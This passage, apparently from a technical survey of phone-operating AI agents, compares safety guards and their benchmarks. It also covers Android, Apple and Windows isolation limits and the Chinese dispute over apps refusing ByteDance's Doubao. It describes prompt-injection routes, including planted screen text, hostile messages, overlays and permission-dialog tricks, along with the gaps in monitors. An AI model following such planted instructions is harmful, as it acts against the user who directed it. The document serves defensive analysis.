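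The paper's "Goal Achievement Rate" is the share of steps carried out, and it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved anything. Some of the numbers also contradict their definitions. With keyword rules, harmful actions reportedly made up 24.37% of all steps but only 22.59% of the steps carried out, which is impossible because the same harmful actions can't be a smaller share of a smaller total. The comparison between set-ups is therefore unreliable.

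On MobileRisk, CORA caught 76.5% of the unsafe runs but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones. Its F1 score of 66.4% is just below what a guard would get by flagging every run. CORA was much less intrusive on Phone-Harm's harmless tasks, where it called the Diagnostician on only 0.42% of steps. One likely reason is that half of MobileRisk's safe runs closely resemble unsafe ones.

The paper also reports a test of CORA on 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld. AutoGLM completed six without the guard and eight with it. The two extra tasks could be luck, but there is no sign that the guard interfered.

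The guarantee covers only the actions that the threshold lets through, so the complete system can exceed the target harm rate. In another test, with 1,075 labelled steps and a 5% target, the method set the threshold at 0.952, and harmful actions made up 2.42% of steps. In a separate comparison of two versions of the Diagnostician, the better version had a harm rate of 5.67% at the same threshold. The share of steps carried out was also higher, 93.3% instead of 90.0%, so the Diagnostician had probably released some actions that the Guardian had blocked.

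### Newer guards

#### SeerGuard

SeerGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in July 2026, screens the user's request and then checks each action before it is carried out. For each action, a model with eight billion parameters predicts the next screen in words and classifies that outcome as safe or unsafe. It uses words because generating an image would take longer and add little. On MobileRisk, SeerGuard caught 81 unsafe runs, two fewer than OS-Sentinel, and wrongly flagged 41 safe ones, 13 fewer than OS-Sentinel.

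Yu and colleagues also ran three agents on MobileSafetyBench with and without SeerGuard. They describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but the completion rates that follow from their combined scores show a considerable loss:

| Agent | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with the guard | High-risk tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 65% | 37% → 13% |
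| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% → 69% | 46% → 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% → 34% | 43% → 13% |

For GPT-5.1, SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions but also more than a quarter of the useful ones. Some of the useful ones were lost because SeerGuard ends the whole task at the first action it flags as unsafe, so one false alarm is enough to stop a harmless task.

#### MobileGrail

The guard in *MobileGrail*, from November 2026, sends the agent a description of what was wrong and lets it continue. The guard is also small enough to run on the phone, so it doesn't have to send every screen to another company.

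A small model can't process a long history, but a dangerous action may look wrong only in light of something the agent saw much earlier. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Daniel $30, and it finds his number in WhatsApp at step 2. If it selects a different number at step 6, nothing on that screen reveals the error. MobileGrail therefore keeps a short record of what the user has authorised, including details such as Daniel's number and where it came from. It lists instructions from the screen separately as unauthorised, so that it doesn't later treat them as the user's wishes. It also records what the agent has already done, which helps it detect a second payment.

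The researchers tested an early version of the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, with one authorised and one unauthorised action in each pair. It judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs when it had the record of authorisations, but in only seven without it.

MobileGrail also treats whether an action does harm and whether to step in as separate questions. In the example, only the final "Confirm" at step 9 sends the money, so only that action counts as unsafe. But the guard may block from step 6, where the wrong number first justifies stepping in. The researchers trained it on 21,605 steps in apps that record the effect of every action, so the labels show when harm occurred.

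Their benchmark, MobileVeto, has 210 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless run in which the user had authorised the same kind of action:

| Guard | Violations stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6, in the cloud | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail, two billion parameters | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| The same small model before training | 64.5% | 75.7% |
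| OS-Sentinel with Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 57.1% |

MobileGrail beat OS-Sentinel by a wide margin on MobileVeto, but so did Kimi K2.6 alone when given detailed instructions and examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OS-Sentinel, which looks for signs of risk, while MobileVeto counts only unauthorised effects. Zhang and colleagues also built MobileVeto with the same software that produced MobileGrail's training data, though most of its runs take place in apps that MobileGrail wasn't trained on.

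On GhostEI-Bench, a more independent test, MobileGrail guarded an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could return to its work after a block. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the guard often intervened after the agent had started to follow the attacker. Only two attacks fully succeeded against GPT-6 Luna without a guard, so using a better agent may be as effective as adding a guard.

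Not all recent results are this good. *MobileWorldSafety* concludes that defences in the prompt and during the run offer only limited protection.

### The cost in false alarms, lost tasks, delay and battery

The guards' costs come from different tests, so the table gives only a rough comparison:

| Guard | Harmless runs stopped or flagged | Tasks completed, without and with the guard | Added time |
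|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Sentinel | 53% (MobileRisk), 57% (MobileVeto) | No figure | 0.07 s per check |
| CORA | 54% (MobileRisk) | 6 → 8 of 20 (AndroidWorld) | 0.85 s per step on average |
| SeerGuard | 40% (MobileRisk) | 92 → 65 of 100 (MobileSafetyBench, GPT-5.1) | 1.7 s per step |
| MobileGrail | 16% (MobileVeto) | 48 → 58 of 110 (GhostEI-Bench) | 4.7 s per step (median) |

OS-Sentinel's figure looks too low for a complete check by a cloud model. Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 25.4 seconds for Kimi K2.6, including the time to send the data. CORA's average does not show how slow some steps were. When CORA intervened, a step took 34 seconds instead of about 21, and these times were measured on a server with eight data-centre processors. SeerGuard shortened the average task slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, but only because it ended some tasks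 early.

MobileGrail is the only one of the four with timings from phone hardware, a device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. The fast version stopped 71.4% of violations, compared with 76.2% for the version with the best safety results. The fast version is compressed, gives shorter reasons and lacks the last stage of training. It also needs 3.67 GiB of memory, which is a lot on a phone that has to run the apps too. A smaller version needs 1.10 GiB but takes 5.6 seconds.

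The guard takes 4.7 seconds per step, which adds about a minute and a half to a 20-step dinner order. The delay matters less if the agent works in the background, but a slow check also gives a malicious app more time to cover the button before the agent taps it.

Zhang and colleagues give no figure for battery use. If we assume the phone draws an extra five watts during the checks, checking a 20-step order would use about 0.13 watt-hours, less than 1% of a typical phone battery. A cloud guard would use less of the phone's power, but the phone would have to upload a screenshot of every step.

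## Limits set by the operating system and the app store

An operating system can block some actions altogether, whatever the agent has read on the screen, whereas a guard can stop only the actions it recognises as dangerous. If Android doesn't let the agent open the banking app, a planted message can't make the agent read the balance there. These limits are coarse, because Android can detect which app the agent is using but not whether the agent is ordering the pizza the user wanted.

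### The window in which Gemini runs an app

When Gemini orders dinner, the food app runs in a virtual window, a display with no physical screen. 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* explains that the app stays on the phone while Google's servers decide where to scroll, tap and type. The window separates the agent's work from the user's other apps, but it therefore does not keep screenshots on the device.

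A developer writing as utzcoz (2026) read Android's published source code in March and described how this separation works. The assistant must name its target apps before a session starts. In strict mode, Android lets only those apps open in the window. An older mode lets any app open except the one that displays Android's permission dialogs. Strict mode blocks that app too. The assistant can't start a session while the phone is locked, and the session ends if the assistant's own process stops. A switch in the code controlled strict mode, so the code alone doesn't show whether every phone uses it.

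In one of the three attacks that Wu, Peng and colleagues built, a malicious app gets the agent to tap "Allow" on a permission dialog. The block on these dialogs would stop that attack, because the agent never reaches the button in the virtual window. Strict mode would probably also stop the attack that uses the share menu, because the menu belongs to Android and not to a target app. The retyping attack fails only if the app holding the data is outside the session. An assistant that has named both a mail app and a shopping app as targets can still copy text from one to the other.

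The window offers little protection inside a target app. The window runs the user's own food app, signed in to their real account, so text in a restaurant's description could still lead the agent to change the delivery address. The window also can't stop the agent from ordering the wrong dish.

### The list of allowed apps

The list of permitted apps is part of Gemini, not of Computer Control, the Android framework behind the window. Google tells developers only that an assistant "may choose to limit the set of target apps it automates", so another phone maker's assistant could have a longer list or none. Google can also extend Gemini's list at any time.

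The list keeps Gemini out of unknown apps, including most of those that someone might build to trap an agent, but it doesn't filter what other people write inside approved apps. Microsoft Outlook is on the list, for example, and once Gemini can operate it, any stranger with the user's email address will be able to send text to the agent.

Google also limits the feature to adults with personal accounts and excludes work, school and supervised accounts. Employers can set a policy that forbids automation on phones they manage. Without that policy, a fully managed phone allows automation, according to Bayton, a guide to managing Android devices. As of June, Google's standard management service had no field for the policy, so only employers with their own management software could set it.

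Google also sets daily quotas for Gemini's screen automation. When the feature reached the Galaxy S26, a free account could make five requests a day, and the three paid plans allowed 12, 20 and 120. Google probably chose these quotas to control its costs. They also make Gemini a poor tool for the mass reviews and false reports that Sun and colleagues studied, but they don't limit the damage from a single bad request.

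### Permission, notification and activity history

Google has shipped the screen automation permission, the notification that stays on screen during a run, the virtual window, and the app list. It has been slower to ship the controls that show what an assistant did or switch automation off for one app.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
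| Screen automation permission | Shipped | Automation that the user never agreed to | Mistakes and planted instructions after the user agrees |
| Notification that the user can't dismiss | Shipped | A run that the user doesn't know about | A bad tap while the user is looking elsewhere |
| Assistant history in the Privacy Dashboard | Seen in test versions; full release unclear | Use of an app that the user didn't expect | The individual taps, and any harm already done |
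| Switches for individual apps | Promised for 2026; release unclear | Automation of an app that the user has excluded | Errors in the apps left on |

9to5Google found the permission in a test version of Android 16. It had three settings, with "Ask every time" as the default, and only the Google app could request it. Android asks the user before the agent starts, which is too early to reveal problems such as the agent ordering the wrong dish or reading a hostile message. Catching these problems depends on the confirmations and takeovers later in the task.

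"Always allow" is a broad choice. In the code that utzcoz read, it lets the assistant start later sessions without a dialog, whereas Google's developer guide describes a dialog the first time an assistant operates a given app. Switches for individual apps would make this difference matter less, because a user could allow automation in a food app and forbid it in a mail app. The consent dialog ignores taps that pass through another app's window, which should stop a malicious app from using an overlay to trick the user into agreeing.

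The activity history has the least certain status of the four. Google said the promised 24-hour record would "soon" appear in the Privacy Dashboard, the page where Android lists which apps have used the camera or location. A second test version of the first update to Android 17 had an entry called "AI assistant activity", which 9to5Google describes as a renamed "Agent activity". On 31 August, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported a separate "Agents" page in a test version of the next update. The page was empty, and neither the redesigned dashboard nor Android Halo was out. Halo is a planned status indicator that shows when an agent is working in the background, like the existing ones for the camera and microphone. Bonggolto's *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (2026) reports that Google released the finished update in November, but it is unclear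 whether the update included a working history.

A list of the apps an assistant used would help most when it includes one the user didn't expect. If a user asked only for dinner and the history shows that the assistant opened a mail app, something went wrong. But if the assistant sent the dinner to the wrong address, the history would show only that it used the food app, which the user already knew. Android keeps better records of AppFunctions, the functions that developers declare for assistants. For each call, it stores the assistant, the app, the time and a link to the original request, and it deletes the records after seven days. With screen automation, Android receives taps at certain coordinates, and their purpose is hard to determine.

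### The Google Play rule on accessibility services

Other developers can't use Computer Control, because its permission works only for preinstalled assistants signed with certificates that Android recognises. An alternative is an accessibility service, which can also read the screen and tap, but Google Play, Android's main app store, forbids apps from using one for this purpose.

Google announced the wording in October 2025 in its *Preview* of policy changes, effective 28 January 2026. It presents the wording as a clarification of existing rules and justifies it by saying that an app acting on its own can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge.

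The rule bars apps from using an accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows an app to follow "a static, human-defined script", such as performing action Y whenever event X occurs. An app may therefore be set to tap "Skip" whenever a certain screen appears, but it may not use a language model to look at the screen and pick the next tap.

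Google contrasts the banned behaviour with scripts that a person wrote in advance, which leaves little room for a developer to argue that a phone agent doesn't *initiate* anything because the user asks for the task. It is less clear whether the ban covers a script that a model writes and the user approves before it runs, since the script is fixed by then but a person didn't define it.

Verified accessibility tools are exempt if their autonomous actions serve their main purpose of helping people with disabilities. Screen readers and voice control for people with motor impairments can qualify. A general assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some disabled users. The exemption is reasonable because these users may have no other way to operate an app, but it doesn't make their agents safer. A blind user is unlikely to notice a strange message on the screen, and Deivasigamani and colleagues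 showed that an agent can also follow text that exists only in the accessibility tree.

The rule reduces the number of apps on Google Play that an attacker could turn into confused deputies. It does less against criminals, who were already breaking the store's malware policy and mostly distribute programs like RatHat elsewhere. A fixed-script app that follows the rule can still read the screen and collect sensitive text through its accessibility service if it discloses this and gets the user's consent and Google's approval.

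The rule also affects competition, because Gemini can plan and act through Computer Control, while independent developers on Google Play have no equivalent. The difference in treatment has a technical basis, since Computer Control has limits that accessibility services lack, such as the block on permission dialogs. It is up to regulators to decide whether Google should have to open Computer Control to rivals.

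### ARTEMIS and other routes outside the store

The Play rule doesn't cover apps from other sources. *OpenGUI*, an open project for running tasks on a live phone, has a coding assistant such as Claude or Codex build and install the app. The assistant is meant to stop only when the owner must act, such as to approve USB debugging, switch on the accessibility service or let the app draw over other apps. These permissions give an agent far more access than Gemini has in its window.

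Since version 13, Android has initially blocked many apps installed from outside an app store from turning on an accessibility service. The owner can lift the restriction on the app's settings page, so it slows down someone who taps through prompts in a hurry but not someone following a scammer's instructions.

Preinstalled assistants don't need the accessibility service either, because the phone maker can give them system-level rights, as ZTE did for Doubao. The phone maker then decides which apps the assistant may operate and how often it has to ask for permission.

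A debugging connection is the largest gap in these limits, and Google has made it easier to use. On 9 September 2026, Google released the code of ARTEMIS, a system that carries out written instructions on a real Android phone or an emulator, according to King of Computer Media's *Google open-sources ARTEMIS* (2026). The phone connects to a computer with USB debugging switched on. Legouge's *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex or OpenClaw can then direct it.

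Google's project introduction, *artemis*, presents ARTEMIS mainly as a tool for testing apps, but in one demonstration the agent plans driving routes in Google Maps and then plays a song on YouTube. The introduction reports a success rate above 99% on the AndroidWorld benchmark. On its first task, ARTEMIS installs an accessibility service on the phone to read the screen layout. Google says this service listens for connections only on the phone itself and sends no data elsewhere. The user sees a collapsed notification and a new entry in the accessibility settings, and can remove the service or prevent its installation.

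ARTEMIS has two modes:

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | About 3–5 seconds | About 15–40 seconds |
| Plan | None | Written plan with milestones |
| Check before a single action | None | Compares the target with the current screen |
| Check at the end | None | Reviews the result against the user's goal |

Some malicious apps move or remove a button to redirect an agent's tap, and the check in Pro mode could catch this. Pro mode skips the check when it sends several quick actions in a row. The check also tests only whether the agent is about to hit its target, so an agent that has decided to message the wrong Anna would pass as long as the "Send" button was in the right place.

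None of Gemini's limits apply to an agent connected through USB debugging, which works without Google's app list, virtual window or screen automation permission. Android asks the owner to approve each new computer and keeps the debugging switch in a hidden settings menu. These steps protect against a stranger who plugs in a cable, but not against a message that an attacker has planted and the agent reads after the owner has connected the phone.

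Developers can also build such a system themselves. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid) describes a setup in which the model only proposes taps and swipes, and the developer's own program carries them out on an emulator. A developer who wants the agent to stay out of certain apps, or to pause before a purchase, has to write that limit into the program.

### Hiding screens and fields

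An app's developer can also hide information from software that reads the screen. Android has separate mechanisms for hiding content from screenshots and from the accessibility tree, and using only one leaves the content readable through the other.

Developers can block pictures of a window by marking it with `FLAG_SECURE`. Android then leaves the window blank in screenshots, in recordings and on non-secure displays. The setting, which is common in banking apps, stops an agent from capturing a balance in a screenshot, but the text stays in the accessibility tree and the setting doesn't block taps. Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't specify how the virtual window handles such screens.

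To block access through the accessibility tree, a developer can mark individual fields as sensitive for accessibility, a setting that Android added in version 14. Only services that declare themselves accessibility tools, such as a blind customer's screen reader, can then read or operate those fields, so general-purpose agents are shut out. An older setting hides fields from accessibility services more broadly, but that includes the screen reader.

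The newer setting relies on apps to declare honestly whether they are accessibility tools. Google Play reviews apps that make this claim, but nobody has to review an app that the user downloads from a website. Android's own testing interface, which many debugging tools use, counts as an accessibility tool by default, so a debugging tool connected by USB may be able to read a field that is hidden from an ordinary assistant.

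When the agents that Wu, Peng and colleagues tested lost one view, they could often switch to the other. A bank would need to protect both views, and it could do so only in its own app. If it sends a login code by text message, the code appears in the messaging app, which the bank doesn't control.

In Android 17, according to Google, most apps can no longer read end-to-end encrypted messages, and many have to wait before they can read one-time codes in ordinary text messages, even with permission to read texts. These changes protect against an app that quietly copies messages in the background. An agent that opens the messaging app and looks at the screen doesn't need permission to read texts, so it may still see the code.

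Since Android 12, developers can also protect against overlays by having their app hide other apps' windows while a sensitive page is showing. This would stop an invisible window from catching the agent's tap on "Pay", but it would not protect the agent from a misleading sentence inside the app itself.

### Advanced Protection

Users who want stricter limits can switch on Advanced Protection, which Google introduced with Android 16. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares it to Apple's Lockdown Mode because it sacrifices some functions to give attackers fewer ways in. Advanced Protection blocks apps from unknown sources, restricts data transfer over USB, and requires scans by Play Protect, Google's malware checker.

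In March 2026, Google began testing a further restriction in Android 17. With the mode on, only apps that declare themselves accessibility tools can use an accessibility service. ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026) lists screen readers, voice control and braille support among the tools that keep working. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that automation apps, launchers and customisation apps that need the service lose functions.

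The two blocks work better together than alone. A malicious app could falsely declare itself a screen reader, but the phone shouldn't install it if it comes from an unknown source. Malware like RatHat would have to get past both blocks. An app already installed when the user switched the mode on might get past them more easily.

Advanced Protection does little about a trusted agent's own errors. Gemini doesn't use an accessibility service to operate apps, so the restriction on those services doesn't affect it, and a planted notification is as dangerous as before. The USB restriction mainly protects a locked phone, so it probably doesn't stop an owner from running ARTEMIS on an unlocked one. Because the mode is optional, it mostly protects people who already know they are at risk.

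### Apple's declared actions

Apple gives Siri narrower access to apps. A developer uses App Intents to declare each action that Siri may call and the details that action needs. A food app could declare "reorder a past meal" and leave out "change the delivery address". Siri could then reorder the meal but would have no action for changing the address. The developer can also require an unlocked phone or a confirmation before an action runs.

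iOS has no counterpart to Android's accessibility service, so ordinary iPhone apps can't read and operate other apps. This rules out most of the malware and many of the independent agents found on Android.

Siri uses declared actions instead of tapping the screen, so it can't tap the wrong button or have its tap intercepted by an invisible window. Google's AppFunctions have the same advantage, but on Android the assistant can fall back on the screen when a function is missing. On the iPhone, a missing action usually means that the user has to do the step by hand, so Apple's approach is more predictable but covers fewer tasks.

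The design doesn't protect Siri from a confusing request or a hostile message. Siri could still use a correctly declared "send message" action to message the wrong Anna. An email that Siri reads through one action could contain an instruction to call another. Siri AI also recognises what is on the screen, so text there could contain such an instruction too. *MobileWorldSafety* found that planted text succeeded less often in tool responses, which suggests that declared actions help somewhat, though Siri wasn't among the systems tested.

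Testing tools remain an exception on the iPhone too, since they let developers read and tap an app's screen from a computer. The research agents in the study by Wu, Peng and colleagues presumably ran on iOS this way. The attacks succeeded about as often on iOS as on Android, so an agent with access to the whole screen has the same weaknesses on either system. The safety of Apple's design therefore comes from the limited access it gives Siri.

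### Microsoft's separate workspace

In late 2025, Microsoft introduced the agent workspace as an experimental feature of Windows 11. The agent works in a separate session with its own desktop and user account, while the person continues on the normal desktop. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could switch it on.

The separate account lets Windows restrict the agent with the same file permissions that separate two people's files on a shared computer. An agent with limited rights can't change protected system files or open another user's private folders, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so. Windows can also record the agent's actions under the agent's name. In the preview, the agent could request access to common folders such as Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and the user could choose to always allow it, decide each time or never allow it.

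Gemini's virtual window separates the agent's screen but uses the apps that the user has already signed in to. A separate Windows account should start without those logins, which limits what a deceived agent can reach until the user signs it in. The separate account is safer but less convenient, so people may give the agent the same accounts and folders that they use themselves.

Microsoft warned from the start that text in a document or on a screen could override the agent's instructions. Running the agent under a separate account limits the damage to what the agent can access, but a user who wants help with a contract has to give the agent access to it. If the agent can edit the Documents folder, it can also overwrite the only copy of the contract.

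## Apps that refuse to be operated by an agent

Screen automation works without the help of an app's developer, so a phone maker and a user can let an agent operate an app whose developer never agreed to it. This became a practical dispute in China in December 2025, when ByteDance's assistant Doubao began operating competitors' apps.

*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes two positions on whose permission an agent needs to operate an app. One is that the owner's permission is enough, because the data belongs to the phone's owner, who has told the agent what to do. The other is that the agent also needs authorization from the app, an arrangement known as dual authorization. The same disagreement has reached US courts. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon said this broke its terms of service, and Perplexity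 answered that people have the right to use AI tools of their choice.

A user can let an agent read their own bank balance, but can't consent on behalf of the other people whose messages appear in a group chat. The user also can't decide alone that the bank will refund a mistaken transfer. However, a developer may also refuse agents for reasons that don't benefit the user, such as keeping people in the app long enough to see its advertisements.

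### The test phone of December 2025

ByteDance and ZTE released the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), officially for developers and people in the industry. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the phone gave ByteDance's agent, Doubao, a permission called `INJECT_EVENTS`, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system components. It lets a program send taps and swipes to other apps as if they came from a finger. An ordinary app can't get this permission by asking the user, so ByteDance needed to partner with a phone maker. Most of the manufacturers it approached declined to give such deep access, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

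Within days, people who let Doubao operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, were logged out with a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security checks. This is plausible because a system built to catch bots could react to simulated taps even if nobody at Tencent had targeted Doubao. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also restricted users of the phone. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank used warnings in their apps to ask customers to disable the assistant before continuing.

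ByteDance backed down in two steps. Doubao stopped operating WeChat on 3 December, according to the business column Shenlan Caijing. Two days later, ByteDance restricted automation in financial apps, in games, and for collecting rewards such as bonus points. Doubao's team denied any hacking and said the assistant required users to authorize it first, left payments and identity checks to them, and did not store screen content in the cloud for training.

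Many users were still worried about their data. Sacks describes a widely shared video, since removed, in which someone's bank balance also appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that Doubao uploads an image of the screen for each step that requires planning but doesn't keep it on the server. Both accounts could be true if Doubao synchronized its written answer, but not the screenshot, across the user's devices. The video shows that the balance was visible outside the banking app, but not that a stranger could see it.

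### How SAEP works

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and the Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale two days later. The release came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules under which developers declare whether Doubao may operate their apps.

A developer can refuse all automation or only some of it. Securities Times' *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* lists limits on screenshots, simulated input, editing, publishing, deleting, and claiming rewards. These limits can also differ by page, so a food app could let the assistant search for restaurants but keep it off the payment page. Developers can declare their limits by building the SAEP protocol into their app or by answering an email from Doubao, and both methods count equally.

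Until a 30-day notice period ended on 14 October, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and apps whose developers had expressly agreed. From then on, it treated developers who had not refused as having given permission. Eastmoney's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) explains that Doubao would start operating the remaining apps gradually, according to risk. Developers can still refuse later, and Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

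ByteDance has a practical reason for this default. Thousands of small developers will never fill in a form about an assistant on two phones, and the assistant would be of little use if it had to wait for them. But a developer who never saw the email hasn't agreed in the ordinary sense. Gemini, by contrast, can operate only the apps that Google has added to its list, though Google doesn't need the developer's agreement either.

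SAEP also depends on ByteDance to honour each refusal, because the protocol doesn't technically stop Doubao from tapping. It doesn't bind other companies' agents or someone who connects a phone to a computer for debugging.

SAEP also does not control how apps treat the phone. On 24 September, people who logged in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings on the new phone began to get warnings about the device and were forced out of the game. Some received short bans for using "third-party auxiliary tools". Doubao apologized but said the assistant had not interacted with the game. GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) cites later press tests in which the phone triggered the game's checks even with automation switched off. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October. If the tests are right, people can lose access to an app because their phone has a built-in agent, even if they never use the agent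 in that app.

### The refusals

When the notice period ended on 14 October, Doubao published a list of apps that had refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) gives the original total of 151. Doubao updated the list twice that day, which is why other reports give 153 or 155. The Paper's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) breaks down the 155:

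| Company, with affiliates | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings, the AI assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap, the AI assistant Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | The video app Kuaishou, the AI video maker Kling |
| Meituan | 11 | The food delivery and local services app Meituan |
| Ezviz | 7 | Apps for home security products |
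| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, two large banks, three telecoms operators |

Tencent and Alibaba account for 57% of the list. The true number of apps is probably higher, because Doubao described both groups as "including but not limited to" the apps named.

JD.com, one of China's largest online shops, had not refused. Neither had the video services iQiyi and Bilibili, several carmakers' car-control apps, or most of the large state banks. But these companies can't all have been willing, since two state banks had asked customers the previous December to disable the assistant.

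A week later, ByteDance began restricting Doubao's operation of apps for banking, trusts, payments, online finance and credit, whether or not those apps had refused. ifeng's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reports that the list had reached 166 entries by 22 October, with 22 apps added since the first version. The total rose by only 15 because Doubao merged the separate financial apps into one category. It is unclear whether the restriction covers questions about a banking page that the user has opened by hand, since answering questions about the screen is a separate feature.

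When an app refuses to be operated by an agent, people can still install it and use it by hand, but a user who asks Doubao to order the usual dinner through Meituan has to do the tapping. According to Jiemian's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, the assistant could still set alarms, make calls, add calendar entries, search files, summarize recordings and explain what was on the screen. It could also carry out multi-step tasks in ByteDance's apps and any others open to it. These functions are useful, but most were available on phones before agents could operate apps. Because of the refusals, the assistant couldn't operate the apps in which many Chinese users chat, shop, pay and order food.

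### The banks' objections

A bank needs to know that its customer wants a transfer, but its app registers Doubao's taps as if they were the customer's own. The warnings in December 2025 suggest that some banks could detect that the assistant was active on a phone, but that doesn't show who pressed "Confirm" on a particular payment. Agents also weaken fraud checks based on unusual behaviour, because an honest customer's agent may behave much like a thief's software.

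An unnamed executive at a city bank in eastern China, cited by China News Jingwei, gave three reasons for refusing: the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data, and unclear liability. The executive feared that screenshots would expose notifications and private chats to a cloud model. Tests by Cen and colleagues support this concern.

Liability is the hardest of the three to settle. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the rent and the money goes to the wrong account. The customer may say they never approved that recipient, and the bank may say the order came from an unlocked phone with a valid login. The model's developer could blame a confusing screen, and the phone maker could say it only supplied the permission. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong, told China News Jingwei that banks lack a mature way to divide responsibility for an outside agent's actions,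 and that it is rational for them to refuse such agents.

Reports of the Doubao dispute describe logouts, warnings and an exposed balance, but no customer who lost money because of the assistant. ByteDance had also said from the start that Doubao wouldn't complete payments or identity checks. The banks' case therefore rests on possible harm, which is a reasonable basis for a bank's decision because a transfer may be impossible to reverse. But that risk is a better reason to stop an agent from making payments than to stop it from finding the nearest branch.

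The bank executive suggested a compromise in which a simulated tap on a payment button would require a fingerprint, face or voice check, or a hardware key. The banks' first objection applies here too, because an app that can't recognize a simulated tap can't trigger the check. The phone's operating system would have to flag simulated taps to the app, or the bank would have to run the check on every payment. Checking every payment is simpler and needs no agreement with ByteDance, but it would inconvenience customers who don't use an agent.

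### Traffic and rival assistants

Critics see a commercial dispute behind the safety arguments. At a forum in Beijing soon after the first phone came out, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". The cake is users' attention, which platforms turn into money.

In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, a user points the camera at a room and asks for a matching cabinet no wider than 1.2 metres and costing no more than 1,000 yuan. Doubao finds suitable products on a shopping platform. The platform may still make the sale, but the user never sees its home page, its recommendations or most of its advertisements. If many people shopped this way, Doubao would influence which products they saw first, and sellers might pay ByteDance for prominent placement instead of shopping platforms such as Taobao.

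The list of refusals partly supports this explanation. Tencent refused for its music app Kugou as well as for WeChat, though a wrong tap in a music app would seldom do much harm. DeepSeek, Kimi, Yuanbao and Qwen all compete with Doubao for users. GeekPark argues that platforms that depend on their home pages and on time spent in the app tended to refuse, while those that depend mainly on orders tended to wait or stay open. JD.com fits this pattern, but iQiyi and Bilibili don't, since both depend on viewing time and neither had refused. The pattern also does little to explain why a maker of home security products or a telecoms operator would refuse.

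Tencent had clashed with other companies over access to WeChat before. According to Caixin's digest, Tencent complained to regulators in 2017 about a Huawei phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from office apps owned by Alibaba and ByteDance. It cited privacy both times. Reading private chats to recommend restaurants is a much more serious privacy problem than linking to a rival's office app.

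Doubao's list doesn't include the companies' reasons for refusing, and Shenlan Caijing notes that Tencent and Alibaba hadn't explained theirs. Lv (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests reasons that differ by type of app. A messaging app holds private conversations, a shop has to deal with disputed orders and refunds, and a competitive game has to keep out cheating software. Lv treats the refusals by AI apps as a question of competition and control.

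SAEP's partial refusals offer a rough test of why a company blocks agents. A shop that worried only about payments could have blocked the checkout and left product search open, so blocking the whole app suggests that it had something else to protect. The test isn't conclusive, because a partial refusal works only if Doubao recognizes every page correctly and ByteDance enforces the limit, and a company may not want to trust a competitor with that. A total refusal is also easier to check, because any automated tap would be a violation.

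Safety better explains the banks' refusal, since they have little advertising to lose and hold the data that could do the most damage. For shopping, music and AI apps, commercial interest probably matters at least as much. ByteDance also has a commercial interest, as it opens all its own apps to Doubao by default and owns a large shopping business inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Sacks reports a proposal to regulate such agents under competition law, so that Doubao could not steer its users to Douyin's shop.

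### Chosen functions instead of taps

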